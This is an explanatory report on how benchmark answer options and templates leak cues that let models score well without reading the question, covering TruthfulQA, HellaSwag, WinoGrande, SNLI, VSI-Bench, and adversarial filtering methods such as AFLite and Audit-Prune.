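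Evans and colleagues also checked whether models had been using the tricks. Scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and nearly all models did better on the new one. They reasoned that capable models should have done better on the old version if the extra options had been giving away the answer. They concluded that models were probably not using the tricks much when prompted without examples.

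The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. Even if the tricks raised its old score to 75%, it would still score higher on the new version.

Examples in the prompt may also change how models behave. Turner's post reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the original version with 256 examples, when the best published score was 80.8%. Gemini may have learned the tricks from the examples, but they also show what kind of statement the test counts as true, so the higher score doesn't prove that Gemini used the tricks.

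### Training a classifier on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tried a stronger attack on the two-option version. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on half the items to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On the other half, it was right 83% of the time. DeBERTa, an older model about an eighth of the size, did about as well.

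A choices-only classifier is a partial-input baseline that receives only the answer options. Its score depends heavily on whether researchers train it or just prompt it. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B without the questions on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. It scored 23% when they only prompted it and 41% after training. In one MMLU-Pro item, nine of the options have the unit J/K and the correct one is 0, with no unit.

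A repair that seems to work when tested with a prompted model can fail when tested with a trained one. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When researchers prompt models with only the options, the models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

Not all of the 83% on TruthfulQA is leakage, though. The options are mostly full sentences, and anyone who knows some medicine can tell that "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is false without seeing the question. A partial-input baseline measures leakage only if the hidden part is needed to work out the answer, and here the question often isn't needed. A choices-only score on instructions would be ambiguous in the same way. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that the 83% doesn't show that models use these shortcuts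 when they can see the question.

They recommend removing the options altogether. In answer matching, the tested model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they measured how closely answer matching and multiple choice each agreed with an exact automatic check, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26.

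For instructions, this would mean letting the model produce the table and then comparing it with a correct one. That removes any cue in the options, but the grader can be biased too. Lin and colleagues trained a model to judge how informative free-form answers were, and it strongly favoured longer ones. Grading against a reference also works only if the supervisor has correctly identified the intended response.

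### Six features of an answer

A language model trained on the options may use facts, style or both. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated style from facts by using a classifier too simple to know anything about the world. It sees only six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedging words such as "might" or "usually"
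- how many words it has
- the average length of those words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. Namjoo and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the two-option questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that every answer was tested once. The two-option set has 790 questions because 27 of the original 817 have no suitable incorrect option. The classifier judged each answer separately and was right 68.9% of the time.

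They also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.715. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is more common. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the same six features gave 75% accuracy, which only matches always guessing the more common label. The AUC of 0.542 shows that the features revealed very little.

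The researchers point out that 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, which was 66.9%. The comparison reflects the leaderboard's limitations more than current models' abilities, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably already close to human performance on the two-option version in January 2025.

Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of incorrect ones. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The z-scores are about 9.3 for "no" and 7.8 for "nothing" under the test that Gardner and colleagues used for single words, both above their threshold of about 5. Without the two negation features, the classifier's AUC falls to 0.592.

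Length contributes little, since correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6. The incorrect options were chosen to be similar in length to the correct ones, and they largely are.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Text the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | Answers | 0.973 |
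| MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations | Answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Answers | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 0.591 |
| BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions | Questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA, a test of physical common sense | Answers | 0.509 |

HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. The six features tell them apart with an AUC of 0.973, which falls to 0.544 without the length-related features. Reusing data can spread such a cue. HaluBench, a later benchmark, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, and the six features give an AUC of 0.971 on those items.

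This audit can miss a lot. Its AUC on SNLI is only 0.591, yet classifiers that use the actual words of the hypothesis get about two thirds of SNLI's three-way labels right.

### How Audit-Prune removes pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then repaired TruthfulQA by deleting pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, looks for the pairs that do most to make the six features predictive.

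It begins by fitting the classifier to all 790 pairs and giving each pair a score:

b = Σ |β| × |d|

For each feature, d is the difference between the correct and incorrect answers, measured in standard deviations, and β is the classifier's weight. The sum includes only features that differ in the same direction in the pair as in the whole dataset. Suppose correct answers generally contain more negations, words and hedging. In one pair, the correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negations, 0.5 higher on words and 1 lower on hedging. If the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for words, the score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.65. The sum excludes hedging because the correct answer in this pair hedges less than the incorrect one.

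Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates the scores and measures the AUC again. It repeats this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, which was 0.53 for the published version. Then it goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that keep the AUC within the limit, repeating the pass until it can restore no more.

The first stage removed 403 pairs and the second restored 89, leaving 476. On these pairs, the AUC is 0.528 and the accuracy is 52.2%. Refitting was essential, because when the researchers calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. This is presumably because removing pairs changes the balance of cues, so the original scores go out of date.

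The procedure kept removing pairs until the AUC was low enough, so the final 0.528 is not independent evidence that the new version is clean. Even so, the remaining leak is just detectable (p = 0.048). At the same size, the adversarial filtering method AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 on the six features. That comparison gives Audit-Prune an advantage, because AFLite removes whatever its own classifiers can predict and does not target these features.

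### When "no" is the right answer

A negative answer is often appropriate when a question concerns a misconception. If someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the truthful answer is no. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through the style of its answers.

The objection holds for individual items, and none of the deleted pairs was faulty merely because its correct answer was a denial. But the cue is still a problem for the test as a whole, because a model that denies everything can score high without knowing which beliefs are false.

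Deleting pairs fixes this but removes most of the questions in some categories. Only 6 of the 22 superstition questions remain, along with 3 of the 16 on nutrition and 1 of the 10 on politics, compared with 78 of the 100 general misconceptions and 14 of the 16 misquotations. Many superstition questions were probably removed because "nothing happens" is so often the right answer to them. The repaired test therefore has much less on superstition, one of the things TruthfulQA was meant to measure.

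Another solution is to add questions where the surprising answer is yes, such as "Can you get sunburnt on a cloudy day?" With enough of these, "no" would stop predicting the right answer, and the questions about superstitions could stay. But someone has to write the new questions and check their answers, whereas deletion keeps only answers that people have already checked.

The same applies to instructions. A response that departs from the wording will often include an explanation, so deleting every diverging item whose intended response includes one would be odd. It would be better to add agreeing items in which the wrong option also departs from the wording and gives a reason, for example by declining to round the basketball scores because precision matters.

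### Flipped cues and model rankings

To test whether the cues affect what models learn, Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new pairs in which the cues point to the false answer. The false answers open with a negation, contain hedges and are 13 to 18 words long, while the true ones are plain statements of 7 to 10 words. On juice cleanses, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and the true one is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets".

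They then trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the internal representations of nine language models. They trained each classifier once on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs, once on the cleaned 476, and ten times on random sets of 476 as a control. The table shows how often the five classifiers that changed significantly chose the true answer on the flipped pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

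| Model supplying the representations | All 790 pairs | Random 476, average | Cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

The other four changed by between −1.5 and +5.3 percentage points. None of the nine changed significantly on 131 ordinary factual questions, so cleaning made some classifiers harder to fool without clearly making any worse. However, two still scored below chance on the flipped pairs. The classifier based on the six features alone got every flipped pair wrong even after training on the cleaned data, presumably because it still gave the old cues a little weight, which is enough to decide every pair when the differences are this large.

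The flipped pairs are good at exposing models that rely on the old cue rule, but they would be a poor test of truthfulness on their own. Every true answer is shorter than its false counterpart, so a model that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. Some of the false answers are also contorted. An AI judge decided that 40 of them no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version, but the researchers kept these pairs after checking all the labels against sources. An instruction test made entirely of easy-looking diverging items and hard-looking agreeing ones would be similarly one-sided, because a model could solve it by departing from the wording only when an item looks easy.

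The ordinary questions leak too. An AI model wrote their answers and was told not to think about negation, hedging or length. The six-feature classifier trained on the cleaned data still chose the true answer 67.9% of the time, so that instruction was evidently not enough to remove the cues.

The researchers also ranked 14 open models on the 476 pairs and on the full 790. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaned version preserves the ranking slightly less well than a typical random subset. This shows that the shorter test is still usable, but it provides little evidence about whether models were exploiting the cues. If every model gained about the same amount from the cues, removing them would lower the scores without changing the order. Some agreement was also guaranteed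 because the full benchmark contains all 476 pairs.

### Repairing one known cue at a time

Random guessing scores higher on some versions than on others, so the last column of this table shows what fraction of the gap between the guessing score and a perfect score each method closed without using the question.

| Version | Method | Accuracy | Guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | Two tricks, applied by a prompted model | 66.6% | 22.4% | 57% |
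| Two options | Language model trained on the options | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| Two options | Six features | 68.9% | 50% | 38% |
| Cleaned 476 pairs | Six features | 52.2% | 50% | 4% |

The first repair made both tricks useless, yet the next attack covered more of the distance than the tricks had. That attack used a stronger method that could draw on knowledge as well as style, so its result doesn't show that the repair made the leak worse. But removing the cues already described did not make it necessary to read the question. The 4% in the last row was measured with the same six features that guided the deletions, and Namjoo and colleagues accept that richer features may reveal more leakage. A language model trained on the options of the 476 pairs would be a much harder test.

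One informal experiment hints at cues outside the six features. A forum comment, *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, describes a language model that sorted the answers without being given any labels. Whether an answer sounded nuanced or exaggerated explained much of how the model sorted them. Counting words like "might" would capture only part of that difference. The experiment is easy to repeat on any dataset.

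Anyone building an instruction test can avoid some of this by checking the draft for cues before release, using both a trained classifier and a list of suspected cues. The classifier is more likely to find a cue nobody thought of, and the list helps show whether the classifier is using style or knowledge. If either finds a cue, the builders can still write new items to balance it, which is harder once others have published scores on the test.

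Running the audit doesn't remove the cue, though. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports an answer-only audit of its new dataset, which contains replies at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, and the paper lists length as a remaining shortcut.

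## Filtering out predictable items, from SWAG to VSI-Bench

Audit-Prune, the 2026 repair of TruthfulQA, targets only the six features its designers chose. Adversarial filtering needs no such list, because a newly trained classifier picks the items to replace or remove in each round. Researchers have used this method to build some of the best-known tests of common sense, but the filters missed cues that stronger models have since detected.

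### Replacing weak wrong answers in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption, the start of the next sentence and four possible endings. In one example, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right ending usually comes from the video's real next caption. A language model writes the wrong ones, because people who write wrong answers leave recognizable patterns in them.

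Text written by a language model also has recognizable patterns, so the researchers had the model write 1,023 candidate endings per caption and searched these for the ones that looked most like real captions. They first assigned nine wrong endings to each question. Then they split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and applied it to the other 20%. Where the classifier easily rejected a wrong ending, they swapped in an unused candidate that it scored as more likely to be real, changing up to two endings per question. They repeated the process with a new random split each time until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling, training a new classifier each round because the replacements can introduce cues of their own.

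The classifier combined four small models of style, which used features such as an ending's length, its words and the order of its most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Finally, crowd workers checked the remaining endings and rejected any that were gibberish or too plausible.

People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, and the best model answered 59%. But a model given only the endings still scored about 43%, using stronger word representations than the filter's. The filter had removed only the cues its own classifier could use. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

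### Why BERT solved SWAG, and what HellaSwag changed

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG, close to human performance. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. BERT had mostly learned to tell human word choices from a machine's. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the captions but shuffled the words within each ending, its accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With no caption and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on the intact items.

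A stronger filter would not have fixed this. When the researchers reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, because even the best candidates were too different from real captions. On endings from GPT, a newer language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the candidates it has, so their quality matters as much as the filter.

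HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, with two-sentence endings. People scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 questions, and BERT scored 47.3%.

After filtering, BERT was at chance on the video captions (25.5%), but people scored only 60%, because many of the "wrong" endings that BERT chose were reasonable. Workers replaced these endings over several rounds, and the researchers kept the captions on which people agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's to about 52%. Some of the difficulty that filtering had created therefore came from bad labels.

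Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how difficult HellaSwag would be for future models. They filtered the WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT and tested the larger version on them. The larger version scored 63%, so a model three times the size of the filter gained an advantage but didn't solve the test.

Much larger models did. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, report results from which one can work out that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets about 92% of HellaSwag right when it can compare all four endings. Without the passage that the endings are supposed to complete, it still gets about 70%. Across the models they tested, removing the passage or replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text left about 68% of answers unchanged. (That figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong.)

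Chizhov and colleagues looked for an explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 validation questions. It flagged implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. It found language errors in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings but only 24.1% of the right endings. A small Llama model also did better when the correct ending was the longest, choosing correctly 72% of the time compared with 59% otherwise. HellaSwag has been public since 2019, so some models may also have seen its answers, though the researchers think flaws in the questions are the main cause. Later models easily detect the GPT mistakes that BERT struggled to detect in 2019.

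### How AFLite removes whole items

Generating a thousand wrong answers per question is not always possible, and retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of compute. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) avoids both problems by deleting items from an existing dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for a test of common sense modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts.

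In a typical Winograd problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two versions, called twins, form a minimal pair. Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 of these pairs for WinoGrande, and other workers checked them, leaving 53,000 valid questions.

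AFLite then worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those. They used the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. These embeddings stayed fixed from then on.
2. They picked 10,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier on their embeddings, and had it predict the answers to all the others. They did this 64 times with different random picks.
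3. They gave each question a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made while the question was held out of training.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 qualified for removal.

In the first round, each question is held out about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers get it right 45 times, its score is 45/50 = 0.9, which makes it a candidate for removal. A high score must come from a pattern shared with other questions, because the classifiers can't memorise the answer to a held-out question.

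This left 12,282 questions. Some of the deleted ones could be answered by matching positive words with positive words and negative with negative. In one pair of twins, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching "exciting" to the toy he loves and "dull" to the one he ignores. This pattern can't be detected from any single word, and a filter based on counting words barely reduced the separation between the two answers in the embeddings, while AFLite nearly eliminated it.

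RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. Given only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0%, which is chance.

RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test when its 9,248 training questions had been filtered too, but it scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 unfiltered questions. The difference in training set size is far too small to explain this gap. Either the deleted questions had taught RoBERTa something about the task, or they contained a cue that also worked on the filtered test. The experiment doesn't show which, but it is a reason to be more careful about filtering training data than test data.

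### AFLite on inference data

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, where many answers can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. They cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000 and filtered the test items in the same way. To check whether the smaller training set explained the results, they also trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs.

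| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Repeating the process left pairs that were harder for RoBERTa, which scored 62.6% on them. When the researchers instead removed the same number of pairs in a single pass, using one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left.

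A low score only shows that a dataset has become harder. Results on HANS, the test in which word overlap between premise and hypothesis is misleading, are better evidence that AFLite removes cues. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs. On the HANS items where the overlap rule fails, it scored 94% for general word overlap, 46% for unbroken runs of shared words and 39% for shared clauses. Training on the full dataset gave 88%, 28% and 22%, and training on a random 182,000 pairs gave 57%, 20% and 14%. The researchers had not specified word overlap as a cue for AFLite to remove. On several other tests, training on the filtered data only matched training on the full data, though it used a third of the pairs.

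The hypothesis-only model still scored 48.5% after filtering, while guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The human score also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are simply easy.

### What is left after filtering

AFLite's classifiers work from embeddings of the whole item. If they get an item right, they may have used a surface cue, or the embedding may reflect a correct understanding of the item. AFLite deletes it either way. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering can therefore remove every item testing a skill that the filter's model already has, even if the task needs that skill. They also point out that filtering rewards models for being different from the filter's model. A new model can make just as many mistakes and still score well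 if they fall on items that the filter has deleted.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested such concerns by filtering four datasets with each of 18 models. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, partly because their scores were closer together. A model usually dropped several places when it was itself the filter. HellaSwag is a partial exception, since BERT was the filter and still scored highest, but most of the other models tested in 2019 were much weaker.

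For MultiNLI and SNLI, Phang and colleagues also checked how often the original annotators agreed on each label. Agreement was very high for items deleted in the first round. It was lower for items that survived, and fell further as the filter became stronger. Some of the surviving items may be difficult but fair, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled. In an instruction dataset, the equivalent would be items where people disagree about what the user wanted. A test of intent should have as few of these as possible, but this kind of filter would increase their share.

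Filtering can also break up minimal pairs. AFLite scores each question separately, so it often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. When both twins are present, the words they share can't predict the answer, because they appear once with each option, but they can once one twin is deleted.

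The difficulty did not last either. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that a later system reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, despite what it describes as little progress in common-sense reasoning. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the validation questions so that the blank came at the end, and all ten models they tested did worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. This suggests that the models depended on the original wording, but moving the blank also changed how the researchers calculated the models' choices, which may explain part of the drop.

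### Training on the test set to find its cues

A filter that receives only part of each item avoids one of these problems, because it can't delete an item merely for being easy to understand. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a filter for tests in which models answer questions about images or videos. The title means that designers should check a test this way before releasing it.

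The Test-set Stress-Test divides the test's questions into five parts. It trains a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and has it answer the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question an answer from a model that did not train on it. The average score estimates how much of the test a model could solve without the images. Each question also gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the model's answer was to the correct one.

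The researchers compare these results with the same model's zero-shot score, its score before any training on the test. Both scores are "blind" because the model never receives an image. Prior knowledge, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, contributes to the zero-shot score. If more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", the model can learn this only from the other questions, so the pattern appears as a gain after training.

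| Test | Zero-shot, blind | After training, blind | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (exam-style questions in many subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

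(The researchers calculated the gains before rounding.)

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate questions from templates, which leave strong patterns. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases are the closer object in none of 42. The researchers also trained a simpler classifier on hand-made features, and on object-size questions it relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size almost without seeing it.

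MMMU shows why the comparison is useful. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, so an ordinary blind test would suggest that the benchmark leaks badly. But training on the other questions barely helps Qwen2-7B, which suggests that blind models succeed through knowledge they already have. Conversely, a low zero-shot score doesn't rule out a large gain from training. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot scores on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions are almost the same (24.2 and 25.5), but training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

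The separation isn't perfect, because training can also teach a model to use the right answer format or to draw on knowledge it had but wasn't using. The gain also depends on the scoring method. When scoring counts only whether the model's top choice is correct, MMMU's gain changes from −0.7 to +5.4, about the same as MMStar's. As with any partial-input baseline, a small gain is only a lower bound.

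### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues also propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, much as AFLite does. However, to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned test they released, they instead wrote a separate filter by hand for each type of question, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. These filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

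To measure the effect, they used LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gain from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

The filters targeted questions that are easy to answer blind, so a lower blind score was expected. Comparing the filters with random removal shows whether the choice of questions affected the gap.

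| How the questions were chosen | Share removed | Gap between video and blind scores |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Random | 19.5% | 12.2 |

Automated pruning had less effect than the hand-written filters, and its milder form had almost none. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove, pruning changed the gap by no more than random removal could. The benefit of the hand-written filters also varied between models. On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the gap widened by more than 2 points for three of the seven models tested. For the other four, it widened by less than 1 point or narrowed slightly.

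The filters removed some questions that did test vision. On the deleted questions, LLaVA-Video-7B scored about 56 without the video and 64 with it, as calculated from the published scores, so the video still helped, though less than on the rest. The filters also changed the mix of skills that the overall score measures, because they deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues advise against using the pruned test as a direct replacement for the original.

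Different classifiers also flag different questions. The language model and the simpler classifier flagged 1,132 questions in total, but only 68 were flagged by both. Although the two methods used different scores and removed different numbers of questions, the researchers conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. They did not rerun the stress test on the released version, so the deletions may have created new patterns in it.

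### What to filter in an instruction dataset

In an instruction dataset, the designer would hide the detail that decides whether the literal and intended readings differ. For the rounding items, this could be the column of figures and its heading, which show whether the numbers are hazard ratios or patients' ages. The designer would train a classifier on everything else, including the instruction, the surrounding text and its length, to predict whether the two readings differ in held-out items. The designer would then filter out the items whose divergence the classifier can predict.

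Comparing the classifier with a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset would again help explain the result. If the untrained model can also predict which items diverge, it is probably using general knowledge, for example that medical tables often contain figures that shouldn't be rounded. If only the classifier can, the writers have left a pattern, which they can look for and stop producing. Either way, the items are a poor test of whether a model noticed the deciding detail.

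The classifier needs a balanced dataset, or a score that accounts for the imbalance. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a classifier that always answered "agreeing" would get 900 right, and the filter would treat those 900 as predictable even if they had no surface cue.

Filtering also can't add missing items. In the first version of that example, apparent difficulty perfectly separated agreeing items from diverging ones, so any selection that includes both would keep the cue. The second version had 20 exceptions, 10 hard-looking agreeing items and 10 easy-looking diverging ones. Deleting everything the cue predicts would leave only these 20, which would reverse the cue. A better filter would stop earlier and keep 10 items of each of the four combinations, which would remove the cue but reduce the dataset from 1,000 items to 40.

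## Sentence patterns and topics that models learn in place of meaning

The templates behind VSI-Bench made many of its answers predictable. Developers also use templates to train language models to follow instructions, inserting thousands of examples into a small set of fixed sentences. If each topic has its own templates, a model can learn to recognise the template instead of working out what the sentence means. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by training models on data in which a sentence's grammar revealed its topic.

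### One grammatical pattern per subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs across a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Tokyo situated?" both follow the template of adverb, verb, proper noun and past participle. Shaib and colleagues compare five variants of a prompt.

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Where is Paris located? |
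| Synonym | The words, but not the meaning or the template | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | The meaning, but not the template | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Disfluent | Random words with the same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

A model that understands these questions should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. If it also answers "France" when asked where Paris is undefined, it may be reacting to the template, or just to the word "Paris".

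To tell these apart, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as Paris and France, and the model has to supply the second. The facts were of 17 kinds, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and came from four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind had its own template, which described the connection only vaguely so that the words wouldn't hint at the subject. For example, the template for countries uses "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" instead of "is located in".

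In the test, each fact appeared both in its own template and in one from another area. For example, a place and its country might appear in the template for genres. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would do equally well in both.

### What the OLMo-2 models learned

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first with the fact's own template and then with one from another area.

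| Variant | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy was about 0.9, even for antonyms, when the template matched the subject area. It fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 when the same facts were put into another area's template. Neither larger model size nor instruction tuning reduced the drop.

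However, the vague wording makes this drop harder to interpret. In one test prompt, the model had to say what the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with". The expected answer was London, but the model wrote "England", which is also reasonable. In training, only the name and the template indicated which fact to supply, so the template was useful for predicting the answer. The experiment shows that models readily learn a grammatical cue when the words don't determine the answer. It is weaker evidence that they would follow the cue over a clear meaning.

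The antonym results were meant to provide that evidence, but some of the antonym prompts don't clearly reverse the meaning. One uses the phrase "lack a superficial detachment" to relate a place to its country. The phrase is hard to interpret, but it seems to mean that the two are connected.

Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article on the study, that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. The fine-tuned OLMo-2 models did so at most 28% of the time, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical example.

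### Tests on models already in use

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a large instruction-tuning collection built from fixed templates. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then tested the other variants of both the familiar and unfamiliar templates.

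On a task of classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for familiar templates and 0.48 for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 for both. GPT-4o-mini answered "positive" to an antonym prompt about what was *not* the attitude of a cheerful tweet.

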